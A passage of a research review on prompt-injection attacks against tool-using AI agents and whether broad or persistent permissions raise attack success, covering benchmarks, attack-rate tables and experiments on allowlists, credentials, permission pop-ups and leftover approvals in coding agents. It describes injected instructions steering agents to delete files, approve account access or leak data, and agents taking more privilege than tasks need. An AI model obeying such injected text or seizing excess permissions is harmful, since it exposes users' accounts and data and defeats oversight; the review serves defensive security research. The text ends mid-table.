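*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, a test environment with 10 real MCP servers. Their 122 tools can manage cloud infrastructure, databases, email and local files. The evaluation is relevant to whether broad permissions make agents easier to exploit, but it does not settle the question.

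A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which needed 5.67 tools each on average, and 50 malicious ones. It then added a plausible reason to each malicious request. For every legitimate request, the researchers drew five malicious ones at random, which gave 500 attack cases per model and mode. They tested four models in two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each step after seeing the previous step's result, and in Plan-and-Execute mode, it writes a complete plan before starting.

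| Model | ASR in ReAct mode | ASR in Plan-and-Execute mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| **Average** | **90.55%** | **79.05%** |

These numbers are alarming for agents that hold powerful permissions, but they do not show that the permissions made the agents easier to steer. Zhang, Fu and colleagues never tested the same model on the same request and injected text with fewer tools, so the ASR might have been just as high with ten tools as with 122. Sorting the existing cases by number of servers would not solve the problem, because requests that span five servers also tend to be longer and harder than requests that span two.

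GrantBox also tested the models without added defences, so its ASR mostly reflects what the models attempted and whether they succeeded. It reports no score for the legitimate tasks and doesn't explain how it judged an attack successful. The experiment did compare models with and without planning, and planning lowered the ASR for three of the four, with DeepSeek-v3 the exception. An agent that has already written down its steps is apparently harder to divert.

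### Figures for current models

The most informative figures from a developer come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it reports tests of a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports figures from the Claude Opus 5 card. On Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% of the time within 15 tries. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

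Gray Swan has since published its own results in a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of them. The two sets of figures may be based on different attacks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Success within 15 tries | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
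| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

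Anthropic has an interest in a table that its models lead. But Gray Swan, which says it funds its public evaluations independently, also found Anthropic's newer models close behind Google's. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1, released after Opus 5, is its most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

Other developers' figures are harder to use. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by May 2026. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent and for up to 200 tries. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors, Google published no injection benchmark, and Meta used AgentDojo. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That implies a failure rate of about 2.9% on OpenAI's own test, which isn't comparable with rates measured over 15 tries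 on Gray Swan's test.

An ASR for a model on its own measures something different from an ASR for a product with its safeguards on, even when both are reported under the same model's name. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked an Anthropic browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an ASR of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were a single independent test, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

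A near-perfect score can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, and that it had trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. That same month, Anthropic's card reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 20.0% within 15 tries against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some testers have an incentive to report high ASRs. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advertises in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark achieves the highest ASR on every provider's frontier models.

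### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang, Fu and colleagues conclude from GrantBox that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at following complex instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 but offered a less worrying explanation, which is that weak models often follow the injected instructions but fail to complete the attacker's task.

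GrantBox's own results give the claim little support. In ReAct mode, GPT-5 had a lower ASR than Qwen3-Max, and in Plan-and-Execute mode it had the lowest of all four models. The newer figures are stronger evidence against the claim. Opus 5 is more robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Schneier notes that Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, is also the most robust of them. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, has one of the lowest rates in the table.

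Greater capability does not by itself protect a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5. The record is probably mixed because developers now train their models specifically to resist injection, some more than others. Greater capability should still make an agent more likely to complete an attack it has begun, while training against injection makes it less likely to begin one. Comparing released models can't separate these effects, because each new model differs from the last in both capability and training.

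### Which tests vary permissions

Most of these evaluations compare models, attacks or defences while keeping permissions the same. AgentDojo comes closest to varying their breadth. One of its defences has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, then restricts it to those tools. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

LivePI's defended run changed the rules for allowing an action but kept the agent's tools and accounts in place. Trajectory Labs' comparison of full access with automatic review did much the same. Wang and Zhang included a scenario in which the injected text told the agent to raise its own privileges before acting, and only 2 of 132 such attacks succeeded. This scenario tests whether simple injected text can widen an agent's permissions, but not what happens when those permissions are already wide.

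None of these tests varies how long a permission stays in force. Debenedetti and colleagues noted this limitation in their own benchmark, which resets the agent between tasks. They warned that if a user gave an agent several tasks in a row, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task supplied the tools the attack needed.

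## Experiments that vary how much an agent can reach

Few experiments vary an agent's permissions while keeping the model, the task and the hostile text the same. Those that come close can pick up three effects. With more permissions, the model might obey an attacker more often (steering), the system might let through more of what the model attempts (reach), or each successful attack might do more harm (severity). A higher attack success rate (ASR) can come from steering or reach, but ASR does not measure severity.

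### Adding servers

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected agents to one, two, three or five MCP servers, and the attacker controlled one server in every setup. The attack success rate rose with each increase in the number of servers.

| Servers connected | ASR | Cascade rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

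The cascade rate is how often the attack also took over operations on another server. Maloyan and Namiot do not state whether it is a share of all attacks or only of successful ones.

The rise is steep and steady, but the evidence for it is thin. The study tested three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It has 847 attack scenarios in all, most of them adapted from AgentDojo and an older injection benchmark, but it doesn't give the number of trials, a margin of error or a split by model for the results at each server count. The figure for one server is also the same as the study's general ASR for hostile text in files and records that a server supplies. If the first row reuses that result, part of the jump from one server to two reflects a change in the kind of attack.

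Even if the numbers are right, adding a server changes several things at once. It widens the agent's permissions by letting it act on another system, and it lengthens the list of tools the model reads. It may also add an entry point for the attacker. The attacker never controlled more than one server, but under the study's threat model could also plant text in data that the honest servers fetch, and more servers fetch more data.

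The four measured success rates aren't enough to show which of these matters. Going from one server to two cuts the share of failed attacks from 52.2% to 41.6%, or by about a fifth, and each further server cuts it by roughly a fifth again. This is what would happen if each added server gave an attack that would otherwise have failed a new 20% chance of success. Starting from 47.8% with one server, that rule predicts success rates of 58.2%, 66.6% and 78.6% with two, three and five servers, all within about half a point of the measured rates. An attacker who simply has more targets would produce this pattern, even if the model obeyed hostile text no more readily than before, but so would an attacker with more chances to steer the model.

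In another test, Maloyan and Namiot kept the servers connected but limited how data could move between them.

| Movement of data between servers | ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Most of these attacks evidently needed to cross from one server to another. The results therefore reflect the agent's reach, since a blocked crossing counts as a failed attack whether or not the model attempted it. The middle row also assumes that users read each approval prompt carefully, which Anthropic's paid testers mostly did not. The figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, which reports an attack success rate of 8.7% for cross-server attacks under a proposed protocol extension that relies on user approval by default.

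A cleaner experiment would connect extra servers whose tools the model can see but whose calls always fail. If the model then attempted the attacker's original goal more often, that would mean the longer tool list makes the model easier to steer.

### Removing tools

AgentDojo's tool filter restricts the model to the tools it chose before reading any untrusted text. For example, an agent asked to count calendar appointments doesn't receive the tool for sending email, so it can't follow an injected instruction to email a security code.

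The filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from roughly 50% to 7.5%. The agent completed about 70% of ordinary tasks with or without the filter.

The filter fails when the task and the attack need the same tool. An agent that pays a bill needs a tool for transferring money, and that tool can also be used to pay the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap in 17% of their test cases. If all the remaining successful attacks fall in those cases, about 44% of attacks there succeeded, which is not far from the rate against the undefended agent. The filter would then have mainly limited what the agent could reach, leaving the model about as easy to steer as before.

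The filter also fails when an agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. For example, if a user asks an assistant to "do what Anna's email asks", the assistant has to read the email before it can tell which tools the task requires.

### Read access is a privilege too

Network operators use agents to diagnose outages from tickets, alerts and logs, and some of that text comes from people with no authority to change anything. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostile text in such records could lead an agent to misuse its tools. The agent had six simulated tools. Most were fairly harmless, such as those for fetching logs or opening a ticket, but one changed the network's configuration and another revealed its internal layout. The study ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three models, for a total of 240 attack instances.

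The undefended agents took an unsafe action in 198 of 240 cases (82.5%). Shayoni and colleagues then tried a fixed allowlist, a list of permitted tools that excluded the tool for changing the configuration.

| Unsafe actions in 240 attack instances | Undefended | With the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration changes | 186 | 0 |
| Reads of the network's layout | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **198 (82.5%)** | **12 (5%)** |

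The allowlist prevented most unsafe actions overall, but in the sensitive information category the rate of unsafe actions was 100% both before and after. The allowlist blocked dangerous writes but still permitted the tool used for dangerous reads. The category's 12 instances come from just four scenarios run on three models, so the 100% is not a precise estimate for sensitive reads in general.

Read-only access can still expose private information, though people who design permissions often treat it as the safe option. A mail assistant with the read-only plugin that OWASP recommends can open every private message and put what it finds into a summary or log that other people see. How much harm a sensitive read does depends on where the information can go next. NetInjectBench counted the read itself as unsafe and did not require a simulated attacker to get the data out, so the information went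 no further.

The allowlist also blocked all 30 legitimate configuration changes in the benchmark. A more selective gate compared each proposed change with a record of approved changes. It allowed those 30 and stopped every unsafe action in the attack instances, assuming the attacker could not alter the record.

The models in these tests had only seven or eight billion parameters and made one tool call per scenario, so the 82.5% figure is a poor guide to what a current frontier model would do. The difference between the table's two columns is more informative, because the allowlist restricted which of the models' proposed calls could run without affecting what they proposed.

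### The same request under two credentials

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates reach from steering more strictly than any of the designs above. Language models vary from run to run, so an agent tested once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones may make different requests each time. Hagverdiyev had the model read the hostile text once, recorded its request, and submitted the same request under several credentials, resetting the simulated files, calendar, mail and payments to the same state before each replay.

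Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, and text in the retrieved material leads the model to request the report's deletion. The service deletes the file if the agent has a broad credential but refuses if the credential only allows reading that file, even though the model makes the same mistake in both cases.

Five small models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading hostile text. In 2,054 of them, or 32%, the model requested something outside the user's task. Of those requests, 1,649 ran under the broad credential and none ran under the narrow ones. The other 405 failed even under the broad credential for unrelated reasons, so their failure can't be attributed to narrow credentials. An overall attack success rate alone would not distinguish these 405 failures from the 1,649 requests that the narrow credentials stopped.

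Two of the narrow conditions each added a further safeguard. One tied the token to a secret key held by its rightful user, which guards against stolen or replayed credentials. The other left the decision to a separate policy program outside the service. Neither changed the result. In the main experiment, the attacker only steered the agent and did not steal a token, so the key's protection did not apply.

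Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced boundary should produce a zero, and he had written each task's boundary himself. A real service would have to work out what the task allows from a user's request, and could get it wrong. Narrow credentials also cannot prevent misuse within the boundary, as when an agent in an earlier pilot made a legitimate payment twice.

The model saw the same tools in every condition and made its request before any credential came into play, so the breadth of its permissions could not affect whether an attack steered it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent that sees more tools, or knows that it holds administrator rights, is easier to mislead.

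### Agents that pick stronger tools than they need

Even when someone else decides what an agent can reach, the agent chooses which of its permissions to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents make this choice when nobody is attacking them. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with six tools that could all do the job, but three had more privilege than it required. To answer a question about someone's calendar, for instance, an agent might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that opens the whole workspace, including mail and files. The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then went through the tasks that passed. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.

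The researchers also made the weaker tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. They counted a case as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases, including Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10% of cases.

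Failures had a large effect even on the careful models. GPT-5.2 picked a stronger tool straight away in only 5 cases, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A dropped connection is not evidence that a task needs more privilege, and each agent still had another weak tool to try, although a person whose first two tools had failed might well switch to the administrator's version too.

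GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on the same type of risk, which was making a lasting change when a temporary one would do. GPT-5.2 did this in 16.5% of the relevant cases and Claude in 6.6%.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from using strong tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way with an existing method, and both became much less likely to do harm. But the rate of unnecessary strong-tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

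There was no attacker, so none of these rates is an ASR. An agent's habits also don't change what a successful attacker can reach, because a steered agent can call a strong tool even if it normally wouldn't. But habits can matter indirectly. An agent that opens the whole workspace to check one appointment pulls more private data into its context, where an attacker could use it through an injected instruction. An owner who trims permissions based on which ones the agent uses will also conclude that it needs the strong ones.

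### Agents that answer permission pop-ups

In the calendar example, the agent already held the stronger permission. On a phone, an agent can also gain new permissions by pressing "Allow" when an app requests access through a pop-up. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports what four models did when such a pop-up interrupted an ordinary task.

The researchers used one agent framework, five Android apps and 67 tasks. At the third step of each task, they showed the agent a pop-up they had made that requested a permission. Some requests were necessary, such as a clock app asking to send notifications so that an alarm could sound. Others were unnecessary, such as the same app asking for the microphone so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. The researchers ran each task on each model with four levels of request, for 1,072 trials in all. They then repeated the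 test with an added instruction to work out whether the task strictly needed the permission and to refuse if it did not.

| Model | Necessary requests granted | Unnecessary requests granted | Necessary, with the instruction | Unnecessary, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
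| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0% |

The instruction almost eliminated unnecessary grants, largely because it made the agents refuse most requests, including necessary ones. In a smaller test with calendar tasks, however, some combinations of model and prompt refused every unnecessary request and granted every necessary one.

Two controlled comparisons show that both the app making a request and the agent's task influenced whether the agent granted it. In the first, agents worked in the calendar, and the researchers changed only the name of the requesting app. Agents granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from the calendar and in none of 32 when it came from a music app. The calendar had no such advantage when agents were working in the music app. The second comparison changed the task but kept the same pop-up, in which the calendar asked for the user's contacts in order to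 share playlists, a request that makes little sense. Agents granted it in 6 of 41 trials during music tasks and 43 of 56 during calendar tasks.

The agents therefore seem to have judged requests more by whether they fitted the current task than by whether the stated reason held up. No attacker took part, and the pop-ups were artificial, so the results do not show how often an outsider could exploit this. But an attacker would also try to make a request look like part of the current task.

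### When an attacker asks for the grant

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested attacks on a browser agent working in a session where its user had already signed in. The attacker could write text on one page that the agent read. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and the attacker wanted the agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account, much as a user approves an OAuth grant. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some set-up work, and the attacker wanted it to register a webhook, an address to which a service sends an account's future events. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

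Hossen also tested a gate inside the service that received the request. Before the agent started, the gate was given a list of what the user's task authorised, such as a particular client's access to a particular account. It refused everything else. The list was empty for both attacked tasks.

| Condition | Runs | Runs in which the agent sent the request | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|---|---|
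| Hostile note, no gate | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Hostile note, with gate | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless note | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| User asks for the action, with gate | 73 | 73 | 73 |

The first two rows separate steering from reach about as well as a live test can. The agents sent the forbidden request every time, and often repeated it after a refusal, so the gate did not change what they tried to do. All of its protection came from limiting what the request could achieve.

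The 92 harmless runs show that agents don't seek out these grants unprompted, but the 72 about account access are weaker evidence. In those runs, the harmless page did not link to the approval screen, so the agent had no obvious way to reach it. The 20 webhook runs kept the link to the relevant settings.

A success rate of 100% also depends partly on how the note is written and displayed. Each scenario in the main test used one direct, clearly visible note. In additional tests on a different version of the pages, a less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 on GPT-5.4.

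Hossen also told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise a grant. The attack on account access still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, it succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs on pages whose code and wording labelled the parties and marked the note as untrusted. Real attackers do not label their text, so a developer who tested on the labelled pages would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

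In another test, the user did authorise access, but for a different account from the one on the screen. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the gate blocked it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and approved nothing.

The attacker could still influence the user with the gate in place. In 49 of the 53 gated runs about account access, the agent's final report listed approving the request as a next step. A user who trusts the report may then approve the request themselves, and the gate cannot prevent that if it checks only agents' requests.

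A successful attack of this kind would give the attacker their own access, which would last after the agent's session ends, whereas in the other experiments the attacker borrows the agent's permissions for one action. Hossen's test server recorded the approval without issuing a real token, so the experiment measured how often agents gave access away, not what an attacker could have done with it.

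### What each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect it can show |
|---|---|---|
| More MCP servers | Tools, systems within reach and possibly entry points | Steering and reach, mixed together |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | Tools offered to the model | Mostly reach |
| Allowlist for network agents | Whether one tool could run | Reach |
| One request under several credentials | The credential | Reach only |
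| Choice among sufficient tools | Whether weaker tools failed | The agent's own use of privilege, without an attacker |
| Permission pop-ups | The app, the task and the instruction | The agent's own gain of privilege, without an attacker |
| Browser approvals | The note and the gate | Steering by the note, reach through the gate |

The evidence on reach is consistent, and it is strongest where the researchers held the model's request fixed. However, researchers have hardly measured severity. Shayoni and colleagues count viewing the network's layout and changing its configuration as one unsafe action each, although an operator would care much more about some unsafe actions than others. To measure severity, researchers would have to quantify the harm from each outcome, such as the money lost or the number of records exposed, and compare it between agents with broad and narrow permissions.

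The browser experiment measures steering, but the agent worked in the same signed-in session throughout, so the experiment doesn't compare broad and narrow access. Only the tool filter and the added servers changed what the model could see during an attack. Maloyan and Namiot published only the success rates, but they logged every message between the agents and their servers, so it should be possible to tell from the logs whether agents with five servers attempted the attacker's goal more often than agents with one.

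## Experiments that vary how long approvals last

In Hossen's browser test, an approval would have outlasted the session in which the agent gave it, but the test stopped once the request went through. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens afterwards by running the same attacks on the same models with and without approvals left over from earlier, harmless tasks. No other experiment tests persistence as directly, so most conclusions about it depend on this study.

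The study calls these leftover approvals residual authority. The user had given each approval for a legitimate task, and the harness stored and applied the approvals as its developers intended, so the attacks did not need a fault in the permission system.

### How coding agents store approvals

Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight coding agents and traced each approval from when the user gives it to when the harness looks it up again. To check their reading, they replayed actions that differed from an approved one in a single detail and noted whether the agent asked for approval again.

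| Agent | What the harness keeps | What it lets through later |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | Any use of that tool |
| Gemini CLI | The root of the command | Any command with the same root |
| Codex | The opening part of the command | Any command that starts the same way |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project |
| Cline | A setting for a type of action | Whatever the setting allows |
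| Continue | A policy for each tool | Whatever the policy allows |
| OpenHands | An approval for the current conversation | Actions in that conversation |
| Aider | Refusals only | Nothing |

Goose, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode turn an approval into a grant that later tasks can reuse. The grant often covers much more than the user saw in the dialog. For example, a Gemini CLI user might approve the command "chmod 644 note.txt", which changes who can read one note. Gemini CLI keeps only "chmod", so the grant also lets later tasks change the access rights of any other file.

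Codex keeps more of the command, but it saves the rule in a folder that all the user's projects share, so an approval given in one project applies in the others. The opening part of the command that it stores can also be very short. In one of the study's examples, it is only the name of the program that runs Python code, so the approval covers any Python script.

Cline and Continue store the user's choice as a setting. Zhang and colleagues do not count these settings as reusable approvals, though a permissive setting would also let later actions through until someone turned it off. Most of the versions they examined date from August or September 2026, and developers can change such rules with any update.

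### What ordinary use opens up

To measure how quickly these approvals accumulate, Zhang and colleagues used tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They saved the approvals from a number of ordinary tasks, then took actions from other tasks that an agent with no saved approvals would have asked about. They counted how many of those actions the saved approvals let through without a question.

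For Goose, the share was 100% after one task, presumably because nearly all command-line work goes through one shell tool. For Gemini CLI, it rose from 12% after one task to 44% after two and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, it was only 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode.

Codex and OpenCode had nearly equal shares, even though one matches only the start of a command and the other matches the whole command. How much an approval allows evidently depends on how closely later work resembles earlier work, as well as on the matching rule. Terminal-Bench tasks are varied, so a developer who repeats the same commands for months on one project might see higher shares for both.

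These actions were ordinary, so the same figures also measure convenience. After finishing 64 tasks, a Gemini CLI user no longer has to answer 84% of the approval prompts that a new user would face, compared with 11% for an OpenCode user.

### The same attacks with and without old approvals

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested six models using 508 attack cases from AgentDojo. They wrapped the tools in an approval layer that follows Goose's rule, so approving one use of a tool approves all later uses. Before each attack, the layer held the approvals from 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 harmless earlier tasks.

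The researchers fixed these histories in advance, without checking whether the approvals would help the attacker. Any overlap between what the user had approved and what the attacker needed was therefore accidental. In every condition, the agent also kept the permissions its current task required.

The researchers recorded the attempt rate, the admission rate and the success rate of admitted actions separately. An attack that triggered a request for approval counted as stopped, so the attack success rate (ASR) was zero for every model when there were no approvals from earlier tasks. The table shows what changed after 64 tasks.

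| Model | Attempt rate, no old approvals | Attempt rate, 64 tasks | Admission rate, 64 tasks | Success once admitted, 64 tasks | ASR, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3% | 47.6% | 99.5% | 74.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 36.2% | 98.2% | 66.7% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 15.4% | 100% | 74.0% | 11.4% |
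| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 100% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 is a good example to work through. After 64 earlier tasks it attempted the harmful action in 40.8% of cases. The old approvals let 99.5% of those attempts run without a question, and 68.7% of the actions that ran gave the attacker what they wanted:

0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279

With no old approvals, the middle factor is zero, so the product is also zero. GPT-4.1's attempt rate rose by only four points, so nearly all of the increase in attack success rate came from the admission rate, as the argument from least privilege predicts. The models could not see the list of grants and could learn about it only from whether a call went through or was blocked.

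Gemini's attempt rate fell by almost half as approvals accumulated, but its attack success rate rose from zero to the highest of the six. Judged by attempts alone, the agent would have seemed safer with a long history of approvals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that messages about blocked calls may have changed the rest of a run, but they don't claim that this explains the drop in attempts.

Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in one case out of 508 at every history length. Once the history reached 16 tasks, the approval layer allowed that attempt, but the attempt did not achieve the attacker's goal. Claude's attack success rate therefore stayed at zero even though the permission system no longer provided any protection. This result is reassuring about the model, but the attacks used one fixed template, and an attacker who found wording that worked on Claude would have met no further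 obstacle.

GPT-4.1's ASR rose mostly over the early tasks, from 5.3% after one task to 13.6% after four, 23.2% after 16 and 27.9% after 64. With a matching rule as broad as Goose's, clearing old approvals once a month would therefore do little to protect someone who gives an agent several tasks a day.

The statistical uncertainty is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 23.6 to 32.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 7.8 to 15.6 for DeepSeek, while Llama's includes zero. AgentDojo's small number of user tasks is a bigger concern, because the approvals from 64 of them can cover nearly every tool that changes anything. The admission rate might rise more slowly for an agent with hundreds of tools and varied work.

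### Narrower approvals

Zhang and colleagues then used the same 64 tasks and attacks but changed how much of each approval the harness stored. With tool-level matching, approving one email approves all email. Scope-level matching also requires the target to belong to the same wider group, such as the domain of the recipient's address. Exact-resource matching requires the same recipient, account or file.

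They also tried two systems that tie permissions to the current task. Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request, and PAuth allows only actions that the current task justifies.

| ASR after 64 tasks | Tool-level | Scope-level | Exact-resource | Progent | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
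| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |

Breadth and persistence interact, as old approvals do much less damage when each covers very little. All the approvals in the first three columns lasted equally long, but the ASR across these four models fell from 11.4–35.1% with tool-level matching to 1.6–11.6% with scope-level matching and 1.2–3.9% with exact-resource matching.

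Exact matching still lets some attacks through because the harness checks the action but not the agent's reason for taking it. Suppose a user approves emailing the minutes of a meeting to Anna, and the resulting grant covers sending email to Anna. A month later, the assistant reads hostile text containing an instruction to send her the company's salary list. The grant matches because the tool and the recipient are the same, and the harness doesn't compare the original task or the contents of the message.

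PAuth's zeros are weak evidence of how well it works, because in all 508 cases the attacker's goal required an action that the user's task did not. Any rule that allows only the current task's actions would have stopped every attack. A control that discarded old approvals also scored zero. In practice, an attack can need the same tools as the user's task, and AgentDojo's tool filter failed in such cases.

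The table also doesn't show which system is better, because Zhang and colleagues tested only part of each. They left out PAuth's tracking of where an action's inputs come from, and they used the policy Progent writes at the start of a task without its later updates. PAuth also achieves its result by not letting approvals carry over between tasks, so a user who needs the same action in a later task has to approve it again.

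### A test on working products

The AgentDojo experiment imitated the approval rules of real products. Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose with their own approval mechanisms on 55 cases built from Terminal-Bench. In these cases, the command the user had approved stayed the same, but something it relied on had changed, such as the contents of a file.

Each case ran five times with stored approvals and five times without. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents. The test used a harmless marker to detect whether the changed material had taken effect, so it shows whether an unapproved effect occurred but not how much damage that effect could do.

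The products with broader matching did worse. Old approvals increased the attack success rate for four of the five kinds of change in Goose and three in Gemini CLI, while Codex showed only limited increases. The largest increases came when the contents of an approved script changed, but only two cases were of this kind. In those cases, the rate rose by 30 percentage points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. For the two most common kinds of change, with about 20 cases each, the increase was at most 46 points.

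These results show a second weakness of exact matching, the gap between check and action that Bishop and Dilger described. The effect of a command can change after approval even if its text stays exactly the same.

The average of 24.9 points covers only situations where an attack was possible, so it does not estimate how many of a user's old approvals are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues began with 133 candidates and kept the 55 in which they could show that the changed material affected the approved action. They selected these without running any agent, which guards against picking the cases where the attack happened to work.

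The test also depended on how the simulated user behaved. In the Goose case that the researchers describe in detail, the simulated user chose "always allow" during the harmless task, but refused when the agent asked for permission during the attack. Few people who grant permission that carelessly would later be careful enough to refuse.

### What happens if the user says yes

The AgentDojo experiment treated every request for approval as a successful defence, but a request is only a question, and users often say yes. Suppose that users approved half of the harmful actions they were asked about. GPT-4.1's ASR without old approvals would then be about 13%:

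0.368 × 0.5 × 0.687 ≈ 0.126

This estimate uses the 68.7% success rate from the runs with old approvals, because no harmful action ran without them and so their success rate could not be measured. With old approvals, the ASR would stay at about 28%, since hardly any attempts still lead to a question. The gap between the two conditions would shrink from 28 points to 15.

The true size of the effect therefore depends on how often people approve harmful requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts overall, and Anthropic later gave a figure of 97%. But most of those requests were probably harmless, so approving them was correct. Users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they don't agree to everything.

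Two experiments measured how people responded to requests they should have refused. In one, by Anthropic, paid testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. For the other, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

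Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the seven overreaching actions. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled the routine actions and passed ten to each participant, who approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them.

Approval also varied a lot with the action. In the group that decided everything, 88.2% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. An attacker would presumably aim for requests that people usually approve, like the phone call. Nobody in the simulation stood to lose real money, and no attacker designed the actions, so approval rates in real attacks could be higher or lower.

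Putting these approval rates into the same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives a range for the effect of old approvals.

| Share of harmful requests approved | Source of the rate | ASR without old approvals | ASR with approvals from 64 tasks | Gap |
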